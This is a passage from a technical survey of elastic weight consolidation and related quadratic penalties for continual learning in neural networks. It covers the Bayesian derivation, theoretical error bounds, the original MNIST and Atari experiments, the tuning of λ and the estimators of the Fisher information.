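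In the second version of the example, where L_A = 5x² and L_B = ½(x + y − 1)², fine-tuning with the penalty also reaches the joint solution that plain fine-tuning missed. The Hessian of L_A is diag(10, 0), so the penalty doesn't restrict y. The penalised minimum is (0, 1), where both losses are zero. The best uniform penalty lowers the total loss only to 0.36.

A stricter approach is to forbid any move that raises the quadratic estimate, by requiring (θ − θ*_A)ᵀH(θ − θ*_A) = 0. Lanzillotta and colleagues show that orthogonal gradient descent, which keeps each update perpendicular to stored gradients of the old outputs, satisfies this constraint when the quadratic approximation holds. In the second version of the example, the constraint fixes x, leaves y free and also leads to (0, 1). In the first version, both parameters affect L_A, so the constraint allows no movement. A penalty can instead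 allow a little damage to task A in exchange for a larger gain on task B.

### The source posterior as a prior

Kirkpatrick and colleagues justify the penalty with probability theory. In this account, a probability distribution describes which parameter values are plausible. The prior p(θ) is the distribution before any data, and the posterior p(θ|D) is the distribution after taking the data D into account. If the two tasks' data sets, D_A and D_B, are independent for any given θ, Bayes' rule gives

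log p(θ|D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B|θ) + log p(θ|D_A) − log p(D_B|D_A)

The first term on the right is −L_B, where L_B is the sum of −log p_θ(y|x) over the new examples. The second is the log of the source posterior, which now serves as the prior for task B and contains all the information the source data provide about θ. The last term does not depend on θ. Huszár (2017) points out in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* that the original paper gives this term as log p(D_B), a harmless slip because training never uses it.

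For a neural network, the exact source posterior is too complicated to compute or store. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian distribution centred at its peak. Training on task A has already found a peak, θ*_A. At a peak the gradient is zero, so the second-order expansion of −log p(θ|D_A) is a constant plus ½(θ − θ*_A)ᵀH(θ − θ*_A). This is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian with mean θ*_A and precision H, where precision is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The most probable θ given both data sets is therefore approximately the one that minimises

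L_B(θ) + ½(θ − θ*_A)ᵀH(θ − θ*_A)

This is the earlier penalty with λ = 1. In the two-parameter example, the precision of 10 along x gives a standard deviation of about 0.32, and the precision of 0.1 along y gives one of about 3.2. Plain fine-tuning moves x by more than three standard deviations and y by less than a third of one.

In this derivation, H includes the curvature of the original prior. A common choice is a Gaussian prior centred at zero, which corresponds to weight decay, a training technique that steadily shrinks the parameters. According to Huszár's derivation, this prior adds the same constant to every diagonal entry of H. Including the prior also fixes a small flaw in the plain Taylor argument, which omits the gradient of L_A. With weight decay, training stops where the decay balances that gradient, so the gradient is not zero. The gradient of the log posterior is zero there,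 so the expansion can omit it without losing anything.

The review *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) classifies elastic weight consolidation as maximum a posteriori estimation, which looks for the single most probable θ rather than keeping the whole distribution. The probabilistic account still provides a check on the approximation, because λ should need no tuning if the Gaussian is accurate. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, suggest that a best value far from 1 indicates a poor fit. On a sequence of 50 permuted MNIST tasks, they got the best validation results at λ = 3. At λ = 1, the network learned the newest task well but lost accuracy on the first, which suggests that their Gaussian was too wide.

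Huszár warns of the opposite error, because the Laplace approximation tends to make the posterior too narrow when data is limited. Tuning λ can compensate for either error. But λ also depends on how much one cares about the old task, so one cannot tell from its value alone what was wrong with the approximation.

According to *Natural continual learning* (2021), ordinary gradient descent on the Laplace objective also has important drawbacks, even when the posterior is exact. The paper instead multiplies the new task's gradient by the inverse of the precision matrix, so that updates go mostly in directions that interfere little with earlier tasks. This protects the earlier tasks from the first step, when the penalty's gradient is still zero.

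### When the substitution is exact

If L_A is quadratic, its second-order Taylor expansion around the source solution equals L_A at every θ. Given the full Hessian, and the gradient if source training stopped early, minimising the penalised loss is then the same as multitask training for any L_B, but doesn't need the source data.

*ELLA* (Ruvolo and Eaton, 2013) notes that the standard case is a linear model with squared error. If the model predicts θ·x and the loss is ½Σ(θ·x − y)², the Hessian is Σxxᵀ, which does not depend on θ. A million source examples with 100 features each can then be replaced by 100 parameter values and a 100-by-100 matrix without losing anything relevant to later training.

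These results concern the training loss, but training is meant to produce good predictions from noisy data. In *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024), Zhao, Wang and colleagues study a sequence of linear regression tasks that share the same true parameters but have differently distributed inputs. If the penalty is weighted by the old tasks' Hessians, each in proportion to its task's number of examples, the estimation error shrinks at the same rate as it would with all the data pooled.

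They prove this for tasks whose inputs vary along a shared set of axes. Along axis j, the squared error after t tasks is

σ² / (s_j + γ_j⁽¹⁾n₁ + … + γ_j⁽ᵗ⁾n_t)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, n_k is the number of examples in task k, and γ_j⁽ᵏ⁾ measures how much the inputs of task k vary along axis j. The formula for the pooled estimate's error is the same except that it lacks s_j, a term that comes from regularising the first task. Each task therefore adds its information to a running total, and the order of the tasks doesn't affect the final error.

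Zhao and colleagues also show how badly a uniform penalty can do with two tasks and two parameters. The first task's inputs vary widely along one axis and barely along the other, and the second task's inputs do the reverse. A uniform penalty must be strong to preserve the parameter that the first task estimated well but weak to let the second task correct the other, and no single strength does both. Across possible sample sizes and degrees of imbalance, the ratio of the best uniform penalty's error to the weighted penalty's error has no upper bound.

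The simulations used 20 tasks with 150 examples each and 200 parameters to estimate, so no single task had enough data. When the input variances differed between tasks, the error under a uniform penalty stayed roughly constant as tasks accumulated. With Hessian weights, the error fell to the level obtained with the pooled data.

This advantage may not carry over to neural networks. *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) cites several experimental studies in which uniform penalties performed about as well as penalties based on the Fisher information. One likely reason is that the linear theory compares a uniform penalty with one whose weights are exact, whereas in a deep network those weights come from a rough estimate of H.

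The theory also assumes that one set of parameters is right for every task. Zhao and colleagues note that if the true parameters differ greatly between tasks, learning one task may harm another. The substitution can still be exact in that case, but it only guarantees a result as good as that of multitask training, which may itself be poor.

### When the source loss is not quadratic

The loss of a neural network is not quadratic in its parameters, so the penalty is only as good as the expansion. Yin and colleagues trace its error to three quantities:

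- δ is the error in the Hessian. If a method uses H̃ in place of the true H, then ‖H̃ − H‖ ≤ δ, where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.
- ρ is the Hessian Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the curvature itself can change. Between any two points θ and θ′, the Hessian changes by at most ρ‖θ − θ′‖.
- d = ‖θ − θ*_A‖ is the distance the parameters have moved.

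In practice δ is almost never zero, because H has a row and a column for every parameter. For a network with a million parameters, that is a trillion numbers, or four terabytes at four bytes each, so practical methods use a smaller substitute, most often an estimate based on the Fisher information. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) bases its analysis on the same quadratic formula and allows H to be either the true Hessian or a fixed substitute of this kind.

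A rough curvature estimate can still be useful. In the two-parameter example, estimating the larger curvature as 5 instead of 10 raises the final total loss only from 0.50 to 0.53, while the best uniform penalty gives 0.835.

Yin and colleagues first ask whether a single step of gradient descent on the penalised loss also lowers the true multitask loss. Let F be the average of L_A and L_B, and let F̃ be the same average with the quadratic approximation in place of L_A. The gradients of F and F̃ differ by at most ½(δd + ρd²). Their first theorem states that a step on F̃ lowers F if, for some c > 1,

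‖∇F̃(θ)‖ ≥ (c/2)(δd + ρd²)

and the learning rate is below 2(1 − 1/c)/μ, where μ is an upper limit on the curvature of the losses. The condition requires the approximate gradient to be longer than the largest possible error in it. The true gradient then points less than 90 degrees away from the approximate one, so a small enough step along the approximate gradient also goes downhill on the true loss.

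The condition is easiest to meet at the start of training on task B, when d is zero. As training on F̃ converges, the gradient of F̃ shrinks towards zero while d usually stays well above zero, so the guarantee eventually stops holding. A smaller learning rate makes it hold for longer, because c can then be closer to 1.

Yin and colleagues use a one-dimensional counterexample to show that this failure can do harm. A simple version has a single parameter w between 0 and 1, with L_A = ⅔w³ and L_B = (w − 1)². Training on task A ends at w = 0, where the slope and curvature of L_A are both zero. The penalty is therefore zero everywhere, even though the Hessian is exact, and training on task B moves w to 1. Along the way, the true total loss falls from 1 to 0.30 at w ≈ 0.62, then rises to 0.67 at w = 1. While it rises, the approximate gradient and the true one point in opposite directions.

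Deep networks have many directions in which a similar failure could occur. Lanzillotta and colleagues cite studies finding that most eigenvalues of the Hessian are close to zero near a solution. A quadratic penalty leaves the corresponding directions almost unprotected, which is a problem only if the loss rises steeply further out. The penalty can also overestimate the rise in loss, as it usually did in the language models of Watts and colleagues.

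#### Longer training

Yin and colleagues bound the average size of the true gradient over a whole training run. This gradient is zero at a minimum of the multitask loss. As the number of steps grows, one part of the bound shrinks, a part proportional to δ grows with the square root of the number of steps, and a part proportional to ρ grows linearly. The bound therefore falls at first and later rises, which suggests stopping early when the Hessian estimate is poor or the tasks are far apart. In their experiments on Split CIFAR, the accuracy of elastic weight consolidation did first rise and then fall with longer training on each task, although a rising upper bound does not prove that the network gets worse.

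The guarantee is stronger if all the losses are convex, meaning that they never curve downwards. The gap to the best possible multitask loss then has one part that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps and a fixed part that depends on δ times squared distances and ρ times cubed distances. With quadratic losses and full Hessians, δ and ρ are both zero, so the fixed part vanishes and training converges to the multitask minimum at the usual rate for gradient descent.

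#### More data

Collecting more source data before they disappear makes the estimates of the loss, gradient and Hessian more accurate. It does not make L_A more quadratic. Yin and colleagues bound the average loss on new examples from all K tasks by the penalised training loss, plus terms that shrink as the number of examples grows, plus

(ρ/2K) Σ‖θ − θ*_k‖³

The sum runs over the K − 1 earlier tasks, and θ*_k is the solution the network reached after task k. The bound holds with high probability and assumes that the Hessian of each training loss is exact, so the last term comes only from truncating the Taylor series. Doubling the distance from an old solution multiplies its contribution to that term by eight, and more data per task does not reduce this contribution.

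This is compatible with a result Huszár mentions, that under some regularity conditions the Laplace approximation becomes exact with infinite data, because the two results concern different regions of parameter space. With more data, the source posterior concentrates around its peak, where the Gaussian fits it well. But task B may need parameters a fixed distance away, where the source posterior has almost no probability and the Gaussian can misestimate how fast the loss rises. The approximation benefits fully from more data only if the solutions to the two tasks also move closer together.

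#### Moving further

Lanzillotta and colleagues tested the effect of distance by raising the learning rate, which moved the weights further during each task. On Rotated MNIST, average forgetting under elastic weight consolidation rose from 15 points at a learning rate of 0.001 to 23 at 0.1. On Split CIFAR-10, it rose from 33 points at a rate of 0.0001 to 44 at 0.1, though results varied widely between runs and forgetting dipped at 0.05.

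They attribute these increases to the methods' reliance on an approximation around the old solution, because methods without one showed no consistent trend. With replay, for example, forgetting on Split CIFAR-10 was lower at the highest rate than at the lowest, but on Rotated MNIST it rose from 3 to 9 points, almost as large an increase as for elastic weight consolidation. A higher learning rate may therefore increase forgetting in other ways, and the experiment does not isolate the error of the quadratic approximation.

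### Earlier uses of the same expansion

The idea of replacing old data with a second-order expansion predates elastic weight consolidation. French and Chater (2002) applied it to catastrophic forgetting in *Using Noise to Compute Error Surfaces in Connectionist Networks*. They expanded the old error around the old solution, dropped the gradient term, weighted the quadratic term, added it to the new error, and ran gradient descent on the sum.

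Their method did not even need the source data to compute the Hessian. They fed random inputs into the trained network and treated its own outputs as the correct answers. The error on these invented examples is zero by construction, which removes every term of the Hessian that contains a second derivative of the network's output. The remaining entries are

H_ij = Σ (∂y/∂θ_i)(∂y/∂θ_j)

where y is an output of the network and the sum runs over all outputs and random inputs. Only first derivatives are needed. The result describes the old error well to the extent that random inputs exercise the network in the same way as the real ones did.

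French and Chater tested this penalty on two sets of four patterns designed to interfere as much as possible. After the network learned the second set, its average error on the first was 0.80 with ordinary training and 0.38 with the penalty. The penalty also raised the share of old patterns it still got right from 10% to 68%.

In a second test, a network learned to identify the parties of 20 members of the US Congress from their voting records, one member at a time. The penalty lowered the average error by only 0.05, but the network needed 45% less training to relearn an old member's record. French and Chater noted that the expansion becomes less accurate further from the old solution. They also suggested keeping only the diagonal of the Hessian so that the method would scale linearly with the number of weights, but they did not test this.

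Smola, Vishwanathan and Eskin, in *Laplace Propagation* (2004), used Gaussian approximations for a different purpose, to fit statistical models to data sets too large to process at once. They split the data into blocks and replaced each block's contribution to the posterior with a Gaussian. Their algorithm then revisits each block and recomputes its approximation around the current best parameters, while Gaussians stand in for the other blocks. They prove that any point where the algorithm settles is a local optimum of the true posterior. In their tests, it converged in fewer than three passes when it updated one block at a time.

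This guarantee depends on returning to the data. A block's first approximation may be poor near the final solution, and later passes correct it. In continual learning, the source data cannot be revisited, so the first approximation cannot be corrected. Huszár describes elastic weight consolidation as an approximation to Laplace propagation.

Ruvolo and Eaton's ELLA used the expansion to learn many related tasks in sequence. It builds each task's parameters as a weighted combination of components from a shared library. Improving the library for a new task can change the models for old ones, and recomputing the old losses would mean revisiting all the earlier data. ELLA stores each task's best parameters and Hessian, and penalises changes to the library that move an old model away from its optimum in directions where its loss rises steeply. On land mine detection, facial expression recognition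 and exam score prediction, it performed almost as well as training on all tasks together and was more than 1,000 times faster. It used linear and logistic regression, for which the Hessian has a simple formula and is small enough to store.

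## Elastic weight consolidation: the algorithm and its first tests

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) replaces the full Hessian with one number per parameter. Kirkpatrick and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, posted the method in 2016 and published it in a journal in 2017.

### The procedure

With two tasks, EWC has four steps:

1. Train on task A as usual and save the final parameters, θ*_A.
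2. Go through the source data once more and compute a value F_i for every parameter. F_i is the average squared derivative of log p_θ(y|x) with respect to θ_i, for source inputs x and labels y drawn from the network's own predictions.
3. Discard the source data.
4. Train on task B by minimising

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i(θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

The values F_i are the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Each one measures how strongly a small change in one parameter affects the network's predictions on the source data, and it replaces that parameter's second derivative in the Taylor expansion. Kirkpatrick and colleagues give three reasons for this choice. Near a minimum, the Fisher information matches the second derivative of the loss. It can be computed from first derivatives alone, which ordinary training already uses. It is also never negative, so moving a parameter away from its old value can't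 lower the penalty. EWC ignores the off-diagonal entries, which describe how parameters interact.

During training on task B, the computer stores three numbers per parameter: the current value, the old value and F_i. The network in the first MNIST experiment had two hidden layers of 400 units, which makes about 478,000 parameters. At four bytes per number, the old values and the F_i take up 3.8 megabytes, as much as about 4,900 of the 60,000 MNIST training images. This extra memory doesn't grow with the source data set, so EWC saves the most memory when the data set is large compared with the network.

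The running time grows in proportion to the number of parameters and training examples. Most of the extra time goes into step 2. When van de Ven trained a network on the five tasks of Split MNIST, plain fine-tuning took 53 seconds and EWC took between 58 and 121, depending on how thorough the Fisher computation was. On Split CIFAR-10, fine-tuning took 627 seconds and EWC took between 667 and 972.

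### What λ stands for

When the penalty uses the Hessian of a summed source loss, the natural value of λ is 1. The Fisher information is an average over the N_A source examples, so the Hessian is roughly N_A times as large. If L_B is also a sum, λ should therefore be N_A. Huszár describes the λ in the original paper as an adjustable number that replaces this sample size.

If L_B is an average, as in most training code, the natural value of λ is N_A/N_B. With 50,000 source examples and 5,000 new ones, λ would be 10 for an averaged loss and 50,000 for a summed one.

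In practice, researchers tune λ and often settle on values far from those given by either formula. All permuted MNIST tasks have the same number of images, so the formulas give a λ of 1 for an averaged loss and about 60,000 for a summed one. In the 2025 replication of EWC, Loke, Quadri and colleagues found 1,000 best in cross-validation and used 10,000 or 20,000 in their main comparison. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 400 for Atari games. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), which applies a variant of EWC to reinforcement learning, reports that 25 worked best of five values from 12 to 175.

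These numbers are hard to compare because they depend on how each team computed F_i. On Split MNIST, van de Ven found that one common shortcut needs a λ several orders of magnitude larger than the exact computation does, although both reach about the same accuracy. He advises against copying λ from another paper.

Because λ multiplies every F_i by the same number, tuning it can compensate for Fisher values that are all too small by the same factor, but not for errors in their relative sizes. If the estimate for one parameter is a hundred times too low and the rest are accurate, any λ large enough to protect that parameter will restrict all the others too much.

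### Why a large λ breaks training

A large λ can make gradient descent diverge and ruin performance on both tasks. Setting λ very high is therefore not a safe way to protect an important source task, even if learning little of the new task is acceptable.

Suppose the new loss is flat in the direction of θ_i, so that only the penalty acts on it. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η then multiplies the parameter's distance from its old value by

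1 − ηλF_i

The table shows what happens to a parameter that starts at a distance of 1.

| ηλF_i | Multiplier | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 | −3.375 |

Below 1, the parameter moves smoothly back toward its old value. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots on every step but still gets closer. Above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last. With a multiplier of −1.5, a displacement of 0.01 grows to 33 in 20 steps.

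The curvature of the new loss slightly lowers the limit on λ. In the two-parameter example, the curvature along x is 1 for task B and 10 for task A. At a learning rate of 0.1, training diverges when 0.1 × (1 + 10λ) exceeds 2, which means λ > 1.9. A lower learning rate allows a larger λ but slows learning along y, where there was no risk of divergence.

A handful of parameters can cause this failure. In *How Do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2021) trained a network with 1.2 million parameters on ten CIFAR-100 tasks at several values of λ. With EWC, training became unstable when ηλF_i was above 1 for only five parameters. When they lowered the F_i of such parameters until ηλF_i was exactly 1, training was stable again and accuracy was high. With this fix, every step cancels the parameter's existing displacement, which practically freezes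 it. If λ is very large, much of the network freezes and can't learn the new task.

Lubana and colleagues recommend keeping ηλF_i below 1 for every parameter, which is stricter than the limit of 2 above which gradient descent on the penalty alone diverges. The parameter with the largest Fisher value then sets the maximum λ for the whole network. A parameter whose F_i is a thousand times smaller can have an ηλF_i of at most 0.001, so the penalty undoes at most a thousandth of its displacement per step. That is appropriate if the parameter is unimportant, but if F_i is an underestimate, λ can't be raised enough to protect it.

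Maltoni and Lomonaco (2018), in *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios*, observe that accuracy on the new training data tends to fall as the penalty comes to dominate the loss. Trying to raise that accuracy with high learning rates and many passes through the data can make training diverge, so they trained on each new batch of classes for a small, fixed number of passes.

### Choosing λ without the source data

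A good λ leaves the network able to do both tasks. Checking this requires examples from task A, but EWC is designed for cases where those examples are no longer available. Validation data from task B can't replace them, because the network usually does best on task B with no penalty.

Many published results avoid the problem by breaking the assumption. According to *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (2024), researchers usually tune a method on the same sequence of tasks they later use to evaluate it, and many studies even tune on the test data. *A continual learning survey* (2019) warns that tuning on validation data from all tasks gives overoptimistic results. In the survey's experiments, methods that penalise weight changes forgot less when they used the low learning rates that such tuning had favoured.

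*Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (2024) examines two ways to tune hyperparameters with a limited amount of old data. One is to keep the validation sets of earlier tasks, which assumes continued access to them. The other is to validate on stored training examples, but the network has already trained on those, which biases the result. Someone who can keep old examples for tuning could also train on them.

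Researchers can also tune λ on other tasks. Lubana and colleagues chose it using the first three tasks of each sequence, then trained and evaluated on the rest. After one pass through each task's data, EWC forgot an average of 2 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 9 for plain fine-tuning. On a collection of flower photographs, EWC forgot 11 points and fine-tuning forgot 13. They attribute the weaker result to the short flower tasks, which averaged only 43 parameter updates each and gave little information for choosing λ. *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* goes further and proposes tuning on a sequence built from a different data set.

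### Permuted MNIST

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first compared three methods on three permutations of MNIST. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units, making 20 passes through each task's data. With plain stochastic gradient descent, accuracy on the first permutation dropped as soon as training on the second began and kept falling. A uniform penalty reduced the forgetting considerably but prevented the network from learning the second permutation properly. With EWC, the network learned the new permutations and stayed accurate on the old ones.

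They then used a longer sequence to compare EWC with dropout, which had coped with at most two permutations in earlier work. To give dropout its best chance, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, with hidden layers of 400 to 2,000 units and up to 100 passes per task. Average accuracy with dropout still fell as tasks accumulated, whereas with EWC the error grew only modestly. They used the accuracy of a network trained on a single task as the reference line. A comparison with multitask training would have tested more directly how well the penalty replaces the missing data.

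The comparison also used old data to decide when to stop training and which weights to keep. Training on a task stopped once the validation error, averaged over all permutations so far, had risen for more than five checks in a row. The weights then went back to the point where the average error on the earlier tasks was lowest. When Loke and colleagues applied such a rule, most tasks got only about two passes of useful training. The rule stopped training because of forgetting rather than overfitting, so the rule itself used old data to protect against forgetting.

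Loke and colleagues confirmed that EWC forgets less than plain training or a uniform penalty on three permutations, but their accuracy was lower than in the original. They suggest that differences in tuning or network design, or undisclosed training tricks, might explain the gap. The original paper had no official code and did not explain how to compute the Fisher information. When Loke and colleagues trained on ten permutations with a fixed ten passes per task, EWC was clearly better than plain training only on the first permutation. On ten rotations, which the network forgot more easily, EWC also improved average accuracy.

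The failure of the uniform penalty may be partly specific to permuted MNIST. Pixels near the edge of the image are black in almost every digit, so the weights attached to them hardly affect the source task and have Fisher values close to zero. A new permutation moves parts of the digit to those positions. EWC barely penalizes changes to these weights, so they can adapt to the new task, while a uniform penalty constrains them as much as the rest.

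The ranking can reverse on photographs. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, Lubana and colleagues gave each task its own head and tuned λ the same way for both penalties. The table shows average accuracy and average forgetting over the tasks, in percentage points.

| | Accuracy, 1 pass | Forgetting, 1 pass | Accuracy, 30 passes | Forgetting, 30 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 55.3 | 9.1 | 60.7 | 8.0 |
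| EWC | 62.5 | 2.1 | 63.6 | 4.6 |
| Uniform penalty | 63.9 | 0.2 | 66.2 | 0.3 |

Lubana and colleagues attribute the result to differences in Fisher values between layers. The values were much lower in the layers near the output, where image networks tend to forget most, and the large values in earlier layers prevented λ from being raised enough to compensate. When they rescaled the Fisher values so that every layer had the same average, EWC reached 64.5% after one pass and 66.8% after thirty, slightly more than the uniform penalty.

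### Ten Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested EWC on Atari video games, where a program learns from the score by trial and error. They used a deep Q-network (DQN), which takes the screen image as input and estimates the future score each possible action will bring. Each run used ten games, drawn at random from 19 that a DQN can learn to play at human level. They ran ten such sets of games, each with four random seeds.

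The agent played one game at a time for long periods, in random order, and could return to the same game several times. Each game's score was scaled so that random play earned 0 and human-level play earned 1, then capped at 1. The maximum total across the ten games was therefore 10, and a very high score in one game couldn't make up for a low score in another. The EWC penalty had λ = 400 and protected a game only after the agent had seen 20 million frames of it. The researchers computed the Fisher values from 100 small batches of the agent's recent experience.

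With plain training, the total stayed below 1, the score for playing one game at human level. With EWC, the agent learned to play several of the games, but its total remained below that of ten DQNs trained on one game each.

The agent with EWC had several other aids:

- A task-recognition model inferred from the screen which game the agent was playing. This told the agent which penalties to apply and when to add a new one. Giving the agent the true name of the game instead improved its total only modestly.
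- Every layer had its own biases and gains for each game, where a gain is a number that multiplies a unit's output. These parameters could adapt to one game without affecting the others.
- The agent kept a separate replay buffer of recent experience for each game it recognised, and trained on samples from it.

The network also had about four times as many parameters as a standard DQN, so the result shows what EWC can do as part of a larger system. The agent's problem was also easier than learning ten tasks once each, because it could practise a game again after partly forgetting it.

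### Testing the Fisher values with noise

To find out why EWC fell short of separate networks, Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the Fisher values directly. They trained an agent on a single game, such as Breakout, added random noise to its weights and measured how much the score dropped. The agent played ten full games at each noise level, with new noise at every time step.

They compared three kinds of noise. The first had the same variance for every weight. The second imitated the changes that EWC permits. Its variance was roughly the inverse of each weight's Fisher value, so supposedly important weights changed little and unimportant ones changed a lot. The third affected only weights to which, according to the Fisher information, the network's output was completely insensitive.

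In every game tested, noise shaped by the inverse Fisher values did less damage than uniform noise of the same size, so the Fisher values contain information about which weights matter. Noise in the supposedly irrelevant weights should have been harmless, but it did as much damage as the noise shaped by the inverse Fisher values.

A likely explanation for this is that the Fisher information describes only very small changes around one point. As in the earlier example with L_A = ⅔w³, the loss can be flat at the source solution and rise further out. The estimate also came from a limited sample of experience, and some weights may matter only in situations that the sample didn't include. Ignoring the interactions between parameters can't be the cause, because a zero on the diagonal of a Fisher matrix means that every other entry in the same row and column is also zero, so a weight with F_i =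 0 has no interactions to ignore.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues conclude that their method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant, which they describe as underestimating the uncertainty of the parameters. But a Fisher value that is too low makes the Gaussian approximation of the source posterior too wide, so it overestimates the weight's uncertainty and how far the weight can safely move. A larger λ does not protect weights with a Fisher value of zero, because their penalty is zero for any λ.

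### The analogy with synapses

The word "consolidation" comes from neuroscience. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the synapses connecting its neurons grow stronger and stay enlarged for months, and the mouse loses the skill if researchers selectively shrink them again. EWC similarly makes the weights that matter for an old task harder to change. In *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, a summary for general readers, DeepMind hopes the results will support the idea that synaptic consolidation is key to memory in brains. The results are weak evidence for that idea, since a rule can work well in an artificial network whether or not brains use it.

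Under EWC the weights can only become stiffer, whereas synapses in some models of the brain can become more or less changeable over time. Kirkpatrick and colleagues show the consequence in the published version of their paper, with a linear network of 1,000 weights that learns one random pattern after another. At first, the memory of the first pattern fades at the same slow rate with and without EWC. As the number of patterns approaches 1,000, the memory starts to fade exponentially under plain gradient descent but continues its slow decline under EWC, which therefore retains more patterns.

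Well beyond 1,000 patterns, EWC retains fewer of them than plain gradient descent does. A network in this state can eventually become unable to recall old patterns or store new ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not see this happen on MNIST or Atari, probably because those networks were far from full.

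## How the Fisher information is computed, and what it changes

The original EWC paper gives no method for computing the Fisher values F_i, so programmers who implement EWC have had to choose their own. On the same network and data, their choices can change the values by a factor of a hundred or more.

### An average over inputs and an average over labels

The Fisher value of a parameter θ_i on the source task is

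F_i = E_x E_y [(∂ log p_θ(y|x) / ∂θ_i)²], evaluated at θ = θ*_A

The outer average, E_x, runs over the source inputs. For each input, the inner average, E_y, runs over all possible labels, weighted by the probabilities the trained network gives them. The true label does not appear in the formula. EWC keeps only the diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix, the F_i. In the 2025 post, van de Ven mistakenly writes that EWC sets these entries to zero.

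Take a logistic model with a single weight w and an input of 1. It predicts class 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The derivative of the log-probability with respect to w is 1 − p if the label is class 1 and −p if it is class 0. With p = 0.9, the Fisher value is

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09

Nine-tenths of this value comes from the label that the model considers unlikely.

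### When the Fisher information equals the Hessian

The second derivative of the loss in this example is p(1 − p), which is also 0.09, whichever label is correct. In a neural network, the two quantities can differ. Let f_k be the score that the network gives class k before the softmax. The Hessian of the loss on one example is then

JᵀSJ + Σ_k r_k∇²f_k

Here J contains the derivatives of the scores with respect to the parameters, and S is the curvature of the loss with respect to the scores. The residual r_k is the predicted probability of class k, minus 1 if k is the correct class.

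The term JᵀSJ, called the Gauss–Newton matrix, treats the scores as linear in the parameters. For a softmax classifier, S depends on the predicted probabilities but not on the correct label, and the average of JᵀSJ over the inputs is exactly the Fisher matrix. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) explain in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the same holds for regression with squared error. The matrix French and Chater computed from random inputs in 2002 was therefore also a Gauss–Newton matrix.

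The remaining term is the difference between the Hessian and the Fisher matrix. It is zero if the network fits every example perfectly, because all the residuals are then zero, or if the scores are linear in the parameters, as in the logistic model. Otherwise its size is at most the sum of the absolute residuals times the largest curvature of any score. The Fisher matrix is therefore a good substitute for the Hessian when training on the source task has left few examples poorly fitted.

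The two matrices also agree on average if the true labels are distributed as the network predicts, because the residuals then cancel across examples. For instance, 90% of the examples with p = 0.9 would belong to class 1.

### Five ways to estimate it

Van de Ven compares five estimators found in continual learning code:

- **Exact:** go through all source inputs and compute a squared gradient for every possible label, weighted by its predicted probability.
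- **Exact on 500 samples:** do the same for 500 randomly chosen inputs.
- **Sampled labels:** draw one label per input from the network's predictions and square its gradient.
- **Empirical:** use the true label of each input instead of a drawn one.
- **Batched:** average the true-label gradients over a small batch, such as 128 examples, and then square the average.

The table applies these estimators to the logistic weight with p = 0.9. The true labels are either all class 1 or 90% class 1, as the model predicts.

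| Estimator | All labels are class 1 | Labels follow the model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, on all inputs or 500 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Sampled labels, on average | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Empirical | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Batched, 128 examples | 0.01 | 0.0007 |

If every label is class 1, the empirical value is one ninth of the exact value, because the unlikely label, which supplies most of the exact value, never occurs. If the labels follow the model's predicted probabilities, the batched value is too small because positive and negative gradients cancel before squaring. The expected square of the mean is then 0.09/128, or about 0.0007. This cancellation is common at the end of training, since the average gradient is close to zero near a minimum.

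The batched method is probably popular because the standard operations in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, return only the combined gradient of a batch. The simple way to get separate gradients is to process one example at a time. Two popular continual learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, use the batched method, and van de Ven suspects that most published EWC results do too. The formula in the post sums the gradients within a batch rather than averaging them, which would make the value 128 times too large instead of too small. But PyTorch's usual loss is an average, and the batched method needed a larger λ in van de Ven's experiments, which is consistent with averaging.

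### Why the best penalty strength differs between programs

λ and F_i enter the penalty only as a product, so a program whose Fisher values are 128 times smaller than another's needs a λ 128 times larger to produce the same penalty. Using true labels can change the Fisher values by another large factor if the network is confident. Chaudhry and colleagues, who used true labels, set λ to 75,000 on Split MNIST and 3 million on Split CIFAR-100.

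*Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Fisher values with the running average of squared batch gradients that the Adam optimiser already keeps, which saves a separate computation. On Split CIFAR-100 with the task identity given, EWC reached 76.0% accuracy with the empirical Fisher and 75.3% with Adam's values multiplied by N, the number of examples used for the original Fisher computation. Without this multiplication and with the same λ, Adam's values gave 61.5%, about the same as the 61.8% of a network with no protection against forgetting.

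Squaring a combined gradient has some theoretical support. If the labels are drawn independently from the model, the gradients of different examples are uncorrelated, so the products between them average to zero. Multiplying the squared mean by the batch size then gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher value, which in the example is 128 × 0.0007 = 0.09. This correction can fail with true labels. If they are all class 1, it gives 128 × 0.01 = 1.28, which is 14 times too large. Li and colleagues have no formal justification for multiplying by N instead of the batch size, and recommend it only as a starting point for tuning.

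### How much the estimator affects accuracy

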